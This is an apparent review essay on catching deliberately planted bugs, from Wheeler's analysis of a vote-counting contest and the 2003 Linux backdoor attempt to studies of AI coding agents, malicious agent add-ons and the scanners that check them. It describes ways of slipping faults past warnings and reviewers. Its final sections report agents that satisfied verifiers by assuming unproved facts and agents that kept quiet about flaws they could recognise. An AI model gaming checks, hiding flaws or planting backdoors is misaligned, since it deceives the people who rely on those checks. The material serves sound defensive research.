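Craver took the idea from the Obfuscated V Contest, which Daniel Horn organized in the fall of 2004, around the US presidential election. Entrants wrote programs that seemed to count votes correctly but didn't. Some miscounted only on Election Day, so a test on any other day would have shown the right totals.

Wheeler, who had earlier developed the two-compiler test for corrupted compilers, studied these entries for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US nonprofit that does research for the government. He found the lines that caused each miscount and asked whether five simple measures would have caught them. One published entry contained no attack, which left 40 programs in C and C++.

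| Measure | Type | How Wheeler assessed it | Entries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings from the compiler GCC | Static | Ran it on every entry | 15 |
| Strict limits on macros, which replace a name with other text before compilation | Static, partly by human review | Judged from the code | 9 |
| No names containing a lowercase L or capital O, which look like 1 and 0 | Static | Judged from the code | 8 |
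| AddressSanitizer, which watches for bad memory accesses | During a run | Judged from how the tool works | 5 |
| Formatting and coloring that reveal code among comments | Static, partly by human review | Judged from the code | 2 |

Several entries were caught by more than one measure. Together the five measures caught 30 of the 40 entries, and the four static measures would have caught 28 without AddressSanitizer.

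GCC should have caught one more program, in which the indentation misled the reader about which lines belonged to a loop. GCC has a warning for misleading indentation, but it did not appear because of an apparent bug, which Wheeler reported. He concluded that anyone who relies on warnings for security needs a thorough set of tests for those warnings. Fonseca and colleagues gave similar advice about verification tools.

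Wheeler judged that six of the remaining nine would make a human reader suspicious, for instance because they repeated code for no good reason. One of the six was his own, from the 2004 contest. The judges had kept two of his programs, and GCC's warnings caught the other.

That left three programs that neither the measures nor a suspicious reader would have stopped:

- One prepares only part of a table that it uses to sort the votes.
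- One treats a list of large numbers as a list of single bytes.
- One checks twice for a lowercase "n" when it should also check for a capital "N", so some of Ralph Nader's votes go to "Other".

Wheeler's measures missed three programs, and he suggests an additional warning for each, such as one for a condition that tests the same thing twice. All three miscount on every day of the year, and he notes that good tests would expose any program that does so.

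### Explanations that were wrong

Wheeler started from the contest's own summary of each fault and found that four summaries were wrong, misleading or didn't match the published code. In one entry, a faulty calculation caused the miscount, but the organizers blamed a confusion between the letter O and a zero that was also in the code. The summary of another entry left out the compiler setting that made the attack work. A third described an attack that the published program didn't contain. The fourth used the word "gets", apparently to mean an assignment, but "gets" is also the name of a C function, which the program never calls.

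He takes this as a sign that a fault can be hard to find even for someone who has a hint and knows the code is malicious. The first case supports this well, since the organizers had the program and still identified the wrong fault. The other three may reflect careless record-keeping more than difficult code.

Wheeler also found the faults easier to spot as he worked through the collection, and he suggests training reviewers on such examples. He admits that the contest had sorted its entries from hardest to easiest, which could explain some or all of the improvement.

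### What the 75% figure measures

Wheeler chose the five measures after studying the entries, so it isn't surprising that they fit. He acknowledges this and says he wanted only to show that a few simple measures can often catch underhanded code. To estimate how well they work in general, someone would have to apply them unchanged to a different collection. Wheeler asked for the full set of Underhanded C entries but had not received it when he wrote the report.

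The figure also depends heavily on his judgment. GCC was the only tool he ran on every program, and it caught 15 of the 40, or 37.5%. His other assessments look reasonable from the descriptions, but actually running a tool can give a different result, as happened with the indentation warning.

The study also didn't measure how many false alarms a reviewer would face. Many entries triggered warnings about unrelated mistakes, but Wheeler counted a warning only if it directly revealed the planted fault, because a developer might fix the other mistakes and leave that fault in place. He already knew where the fault was. A reviewer who didn't know would have had to consider every warning. The study included no harmless programs, so it doesn't show how many warnings they would produce.

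The most important limitation is that the entrants wrote their programs to fool readers, and the judges gave the highest scores to the programs that looked most correct. Of the eight that scored at least 6 out of 10, Wheeler's measures caught seven, and he considered the eighth suspicious. The three that got past his measures had scored only 5.3, 4.3 and 3.7. Fooling a person evidently takes different skills from getting past a tool, and this contest rewarded only the first. The organizer of a 2015 JavaScript contest admitted that code was easier to skip over when it had a good comment above it, but comments make no difference to an analyzer.

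Coding agents can check their code for the same warnings before submitting it, so Wheeler's percentage is probably a poor guide to how often these measures would catch an agent that was trying to avoid them. Wheeler anticipates this and suggests keeping the details of some measures secret, so that attackers can't work around all of them. A sound analyzer doesn't need such secrecy, provided its assumptions hold.

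### How a sound analyzer would do on the same programs

None of Wheeler's five measures is sound. Published results from running a sound analyzer on these contests' entries are hard to find, but Wheeler's descriptions allow a rough estimate of what one would catch.

Five of the 40 programs read or write outside the memory they should use. Two others read a variable before it has a proper value, and one depends on an order of evaluation that the language doesn't define. A sound analyzer that checks for all these errors would have to raise an alarm on all eight. Most of the other 32 appear to miscount votes without any run-time error, so an analyzer like Astrée could correctly report that they have no run-time errors.

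For the eight, sound analysis would be more dependable than AddressSanitizer, which reports a bad memory access only if it happens during the run. In two of the five programs with memory errors, the error depends on the date, so someone who tested them with AddressSanitizer in October would probably have seen nothing wrong. GCC warned about both errors without running the programs, but it isn't guaranteed to catch every such error, and it missed the other three.

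A specification would cover far more of the programs. Let *v*ᵢ be the candidate named on ballot *i*, and *T*(*c*) the program's final total for candidate *c*. The program is correct if, for every candidate *c*,

*T*(*c*) = |{ *i* : *v*ᵢ = *c* }|

where the vertical bars mean the number of ballots in the set. In words, each candidate's total is the number of ballots that name them. A program that moves a single vote violates this. The date is just another input, so a proof would have to cover Election Day along with every other day.

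For a few entries, though, a proof would have to cover what the build produces, as with the xz backdoor. Wheeler says the code of one entry is fine, and the harm comes from a setting on the compiler's command line that changes the meaning of a standard function. Another used a script to produce and run a second program.

A contest for examples of undefined behavior in C, discussed in Frama-C's *Results are in* (2012), provides some evidence about sound analysis. Frama-C's analyzer found the undefined behavior in all four featured entries. *Results are in* warns that it would be "fallacious" to conclude from four examples that the analyzer finds every such fault. It argues that the reason to expect the analyzer to find them all is that its developers designed it to do so. The same caution applies to any perfect score on a small set of planted faults, including the seven in the Python interpreter.

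Frama-C's *Finding unexpected bugs in the DARPA CGC corpus* (2019) looks at programs with planted faults from a contest run by DARPA, a US defense research agency. One is a card game with a planted fault that makes a counter overflow and crashes the program. The game also reads one byte past the end of an array when a player types a line of 512 characters or more. Nobody had documented that second fault, which was presumably an accident. A collection of planted faults can therefore contain more faults than its makers know about, as NIST's examiners also found.

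A contest whose entries had to pass a sound analyzer would provide better evidence than any of this. The older entries are less useful for testing language models because they have been online for years, many with explanations. A model may find the fault only because the answer was in its training data.

### The attempt on Linux in 2003

Wheeler points out that underhanded code is a practical concern, citing the attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel. The attacker used one equals sign where a reader would expect two, in a line that looked like a routine check for an invalid request. In C, `uid == 0` tests whether a program is running with full administrator rights, while `uid = 0` grants it those rights.

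The change was in a public copy of the code, kept in a system called CVS, and lacked the usual link to a matching change in the master copy. Larry McVoy, whose company made the system that held the master copy, noticed the missing link on November 5, 2003. Somebody had apparently broken into the CVS server. LWN's *Leading items*, published that month, explains that the attack could not have reached the main kernel because changes never passed from the CVS copy to the master.

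Careful record-keeping exposed the change, but a second developer recognized what it did. McVoy already knew that the two-line change was unauthorized when the other developer asked on the kernel's mailing list whether it was an attempted backdoor. In *Re: BK2CVS problem*, McVoy (2003) agreed and added, "Good eyes, I missed that."

GCC's warnings might not have caught the planted line. Wheeler recommends the warning for an assignment where a comparison would be normal, and it caught both vote counters that contained this fault. But GCC doesn't give this warning if the programmer puts an extra pair of parentheses around the assignment, the accepted way to mark it as deliberate. Gervase Markham pointed out in LWN's *Comments on "An attempt to backdoor the kernel"* that the planted line had those parentheses, and concluded that the attacker must have known about the warning.

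The attacker may just have been lucky, though. In a discussion of the case ten years later, a programmer noted that C required parentheses at that point in the line anyway. The warning depends on the author to mark which assignments are deliberate, which works well for honest programmers, but a team that doesn't trust the author can't rely on it. A contract that limits side effects doesn't have this weakness.

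Nobody has identified the attacker. Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* that we will never know who it was without a confession or a revealing document.

The missing link exposed an intruder who had bypassed the approval process. A coding agent normally has permission to propose changes, so any sabotage it submitted would have its records in order. LWN thought a backdoor could get into widely used kernels only through the approval process, by persuading Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, or one of his senior colleagues to accept the code. They read changes first, and LWN thought persuading them would be hard but not impossible.

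### Cryptography and smart contracts

Many winners of the Underhanded Crypto Contest, which ran from 2014 to 2018, exploited highly technical weaknesses in the cryptography itself, according to Wheeler. His five measures target confusing features of programming languages, so they do little against a flawed algorithm written in clear code. He concludes that specialists must review cryptographic software in depth. The measures can still help these reviewers by removing the easy tricks, which leaves more time to understand what the software does.

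Sound analysis and proof can help in the same way, by leaving specialists little to review except the algorithm itself. These methods can't determine whether the algorithm is safe, as Dual_EC_DRBG showed.

The Solidity contests led to changes in the language. Solidity is a language for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. In the first contest, in 2017, many entrants gave a variable the same name as one of the language's built-in values so that a reader would mistake one for the other. Solidity's developers had added a warning about this shortly before the contest began, and they learned from the entries that it was incomplete. They also found that a solver of the kind Dafny uses could detect some of the attacks automatically.

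Another common fault was harder to fix. Someone can send money to a Solidity contract without triggering the code meant to record the payment, so the contract's own accounts can be wrong. Christian Reitwiessner, one of the language's developers, called this difficult to solve through the language. An author can specify the missing property, for example that the recorded balance always equals the money the contract holds. A proof of that property would fail for any contract that assumes every payment triggers its code.

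Reitwiessner and the language's other leader judged the 2020 contest, according to the Solidity (2020) announcement. One entry relied on a compiler bug that the developers had already fixed in a newer version. The judges liked the idea but thought the code would "raise eyebrows". Another entry used a contract whose owner could replace its code after an audit. According to the published results (Solidity, 2020), auditing such a contract is worthless unless someone checks every later upgrade. A formal proof has the same limitation because it covers only the verified version.

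By 2022, one of the contest's stated aims was to find faults in Solidity's design (Heintel, 2022, *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022*). The 2022 winner worked at the security firm ChainSecurity and used a little-known quirk of the language, which the firm discusses as a case of undefined behavior. The winner had analyzed that behavior in a university thesis, so some of the research on Solidity's weak points came from a contestant.

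The 2024 contest focused on transient storage, a new feature that provides cheap temporary memory. According to the Solidity project's contest page, programmers could use it only through low-level commands at the time, because the compiler didn't yet support it in ordinary Solidity code. The developers could therefore learn how people might misuse the feature before they finished adding it to the language.

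## Measurements on code written by AI agents

The people who wrote the contest entries meant to deceive, but hardly anyone has measured deliberate sabotage by AI agents. Most published measurements on agents cover either the faults that agents introduce by accident or how well scanners detect malicious add-ons that outsiders publish for agents to use.

### Accidental faults

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) traced known memory errors in 41 open-source C and C++ projects back to the changes in which human programmers had introduced them. They then restored the code as it stood just before each change and asked an agent to make the same change, from a description that didn't mention security. They derived 105 tasks from an initial set of 4,993 recorded vulnerabilities.

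A solution counted as correct if it behaved like the human version on the project's own tests. It also counted as secure if the input that triggered the original error had no effect and the scanner Semgrep raised no new alarm. The best combination, the SWE-agent framework running Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct solutions for 46.7% of the tasks and solutions that were both correct and secure for 23.8%. About half of its correct solutions therefore had a known or suspected vulnerability.

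This doesn't show that agents are worse than people at such work, because Chen and colleagues chose all 105 tasks on the basis that the human version contained the vulnerability. Semgrep's alarms were also unreliable, since about half of the 120 flagged programs that the researchers examined by hand were harmless. But those alarms alone disqualified only 4.9% of all solutions, so they had little effect on the totals.

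Newer agents write working code far more often, but most of it is still insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks in seven languages, built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Depending on the agent, the code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the researchers' attacks in 25.1% of them.

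The results varied widely with the type of weakness. The middle column combines all six agents:

| Weakness | Working and secure | What an analyzer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% | Nothing extra, since the property is built in |
| Injection, where input ends up running as a command or as code | 23.9% | Labels for untrusted input |
| Missing access control | 18.3% | A rule about who may do what |
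| Requests to forbidden addresses | 2.4% | A list of allowed destinations |
| Exposure of private information | 0.7% | Labels for private data |

The last figure is one success in 144 attempts. Wu and colleagues explain that checking an array's bounds is part of writing good code, so a capable agent often does it unasked. But which data a program should withhold is a policy, and the task descriptions never stated it. An analyzer would also need that policy in writing, so a team that relied only on the analyzer's built-in properties would cover the weakness that agents already handle best.

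Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%. Scores for private information and forbidden addresses improved little and stayed among the lowest, so a general request for security evidently doesn't replace specific rules.

None of these figures measures a sound analyzer. The researchers mostly ran the finished programs against known attacks, so a program that passed may still have other faults. *Broken by Default* (2026) comes closer to formal verification, but it uses the solver z3 to confirm suspected faults in AI-written code, not to prove that the code has no faults. No model in that study earned a grade above D, though those models are now well out of date.

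### Flaws that agents copy and then recognize

Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, using 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. For each task, they removed a piece of code where a memory error had once occurred and asked an agent to write it again. They gave the same task in two copies of the project, one where similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check and one where it didn't.

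Across five models, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was flawed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%. Warning the agents not to copy bugs, or reminding them to follow good security practice, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points.

Sun and colleagues then questioned three of the models about the flawed code they had just written. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. In a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, it answered that it had followed other code, which had a similar flaw.

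The agents rarely mentioned the flaw when they handed in their work. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of cases. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it identified the flaw in 75.8% of cases when asked.

The study gives no reason to think that the agents meant harm, though a manager might suspect a human programmer who could see a flaw, kept quiet about it, and blamed someone else's code. An agent that can find a flaw on request may not have noticed it while writing the code. The explanation about copying was also at least partly right, since flaws became much rarer when the researchers repaired the similar code.

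A reviewer usually sees one change and one explanation for it, which a saboteur could also give. Wu and colleagues found other accidents that would look suspicious in a review. Their security experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that GLM-5.3 had written security checks that its code never called, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had sometimes replaced a strict check with a lenient one.

Accidents are also likely to be far more common than sabotage. Suppose that, of every 1,000 changes an agent makes, 100 contain an accidental fault and one contains a deliberate fault. The deliberate fault may look just like the others. Rejecting all 101 faulty changes is simpler than investigating the agent's motives for each, and it also stops the sabotage, provided that the team's checks can detect the deliberate fault.

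The flaws in the C and C++ tasks were all memory errors, so a sound analyzer that covers those errors would raise an alarm for each one. It would raise a similar alarm for the older code that the agent had copied. If the team has already dismissed that alarm as false, it will probably dismiss the new one as well. Sun and colleagues advise developers to fix existing vulnerabilities before giving an agent new work. For a team using a sound analyzer, that would mean resolving the old alarms first.

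### Malicious add-ons for agents

Many agents can load add-ons, usually called skills, which contain instructions for a task and sometimes scripts to run. Anyone can publish one. In early 2026, Koi Security found 341 malicious add-ons among the 2,857 listed on the marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular agent (Bhardwaj, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, 2026).

These add-ons are deliberate attacks by their publishers, and the agent is a victim or an unwitting helper. The add-ons give researchers large collections of deliberately harmful material for testing static tools. Nearly all the tools tested so far are scanners, so the results don't measure how well sound analysis works.

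In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that adds up scores from five checks, such as searching for suspicious keywords and comparing what an add-on claims to do with what its code does. They tested it on 266 malicious add-ons, most of which they had made by inserting attacks into real ones, and on 2,000 harmless add-ons. It detected 62.4% of the malicious ones. About 37% of its alarms were false, which works out to roughly 96 (4.8%) of the harmless add-ons. In a cross-validated test, the detection rate was almost the same, and only about 11% of alarms were false.

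The average combines very different detection rates, which ranged from 0% to 93% among the kinds of attack with more than ten samples. Chen, Ji and colleagues conclude that static checks find attacks that leave structural traces, such as a path that carries a password to the network. The checks miss normal-looking operations used for harm, because the code is the same whether or not the user wanted the operation.

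A sound analyzer would also need information about what the user wanted. But it could enforce a rule such as "this add-on may change only files in its own folder" without assessing anyone's purpose. It would raise an alarm for any operation that might change other files, however ordinary the operation looked.

The researchers also scanned the instruction files of 138,133 published add-ons and flagged 2,414, or 1.75%. Those with the highest scores were mostly legitimate security tools, which need to contain dangerous-looking code, so a scanner's score doesn't reliably measure malice.

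### One scanner, three very different scores

A scanner's detection rate also depends heavily on the test. Cisco's free scanner for add-ons appears in Wang, Liu and colleagues' *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), in Yang, Ying and colleagues' *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) and in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026). The table gives its results without the help of a language model:

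| Test | Malicious add-ons | Harmless add-ons | Malicious ones caught | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 839 | 545 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 886 | 591 | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 80 | 60 | 91% | 55% |

The settings differed, and Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only each add-on's main instructions, which probably explains part of their low figure. Even so, any one of these rows alone would badly mislead a buyer about the tool. The scanner caught more attacks only where it also flagged more harmless add-ons.

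Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off among other tools that rely only on rules. The moderation engine of ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, raised no false alarms but caught only 7.4% of the malicious add-ons. Another rule-based tool caught 85.1% but flagged half of the harmless ones. Tools that use a language model generally did better. The best, skill-vetter running on Qwen3.6, caught 93.0% of the malicious add-ons and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

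In the same study, skill-vetter missed 177 attacks across three models. In 151 of those cases, the model detected the threat but then classified it as harmless or outside its task. A language model that sorts a sound analyzer's alarms could dismiss real threats in the same way, unless the analyzer has to confirm each dismissal, as in EVIDENT.

Judging intent was hard even for people who could read the whole add-on. Yang and colleagues rechecked 157 published add-ons that earlier researchers had labeled malicious. They confirmed 95 and reclassified 34 as harmless. The other 28 either did something risky for a legitimate purpose or gave no clear sign of their author's intent. The researchers left such unclear cases out of their tests, so the published scores cover only add-ons that were easier to classify.

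### A soundness theorem and a malware score

Bhardwaj's SkillFortify comes closest to a published test of sound analysis on deliberately harmful code. It uses a simple form of abstract interpretation that computes a level of access for each resource (none, read, write or administrator) rather than an interval for each variable. An add-on declares the access it needs, and SkillFortify compares that declaration with the access the add-on's operations could use. Bhardwaj proves that, within this model, an add-on that passes can't exceed its declared access.

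SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious add-ons and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. Bhardwaj generated all 540 for the test and warns that real add-ons would be a harder test. The theorem contributed little to the score, because simple pattern matching found all 250 on its own and the information-flow check found no others.

Bhardwaj calls SkillFortify "not sound as a malware detector". An add-on can do harm without exceeding its declared access. For example, one with permission to read files and use the network could send a private file to a stranger, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. The theorem also covers only the operations that SkillFortify extracts from the add-on's text, not those that take shape only at run time.

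Wang and colleagues tested SkillFortify on add-ons from Bhardwaj and other sources. It caught 25.3% of the malicious ones and flagged 49.9% of the harmless ones. Both rates were worse without Bhardwaj's samples. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they scanned only the main instructions. These results don't contradict the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that the tool recognizes malware, but they show why a team should check which part of a tool the word "sound" describes.

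### Sabotage by the agent itself

No published trial appears to have tested a sound analyzer or verifier on faults that an AI agent planted deliberately. There is little research on static analysis of agents' code in general. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorted 39 papers by subject and put only one under static analysis of agent-generated code. The survey concentrates on sandboxes and permissions, so it leaves out much of the work on verification, but it gives some idea of where researchers have put their effort.

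Rashidi also points out that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author. That assumption fails if an untrusted agent writes its own access rules. Similarly, a proof that code satisfies its contract means little if the agent wrote the contract.

The closest evidence comes from tests with other aims. The proof that caught seven planted faults in a Python interpreter did not test an agent trying to get past the verifier. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, an agent submitted malicious code, and a human maintainer stopped it. Anthropic's study of logic bugs tested language models as reviewers, which, unlike sound analysis, offer no guarantee. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), a coding agent exposed to a contaminated benchmark put a backdoor in 12 of 30 later solutions, but the intent came from whoever contaminated the benchmark.

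Agents have also obtained a verifier's approval without a real proof. The agent in the SPARK project marked unproved facts as assumed. Philipp cites a model in an academic project that learned to satisfy a verifier by assuming something false. Any claim follows from a false assumption, so the verifier accepted the result. The model may have just learned what earned a reward, without intending harm, but a team that looked only at the verifier's verdict would have accepted unproved code.

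Researchers could test this directly by instructing an agent to plant faults. They would know which faults were deliberate but would still have to separate them from the agent's accidental ones. Most of the working programs in Wu and colleagues' study had a known vulnerability, so an analyzer could flag an accidental fault in a sabotaged program and miss the planted one. An alarm should therefore count only if it points to the planted fault, the rule Wheeler used for the vote counters. Running the analyzer on the same agent's ordinary work would show how often it raises alarms when nobody has asked for sabotage.

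Such a trial would add little to what we know about properties that the analyzer soundly checks. We would learn more about what harm agents choose when they know which properties the team checks, and about how much useful code the team would have to reject. The trial wouldn't show how often agents plant faults without being told to. Research on controlling untrusted agents generally treats code checks as one of several layers of defense, so a trial of the analyzer alone also wouldn't show how well the layers work together.
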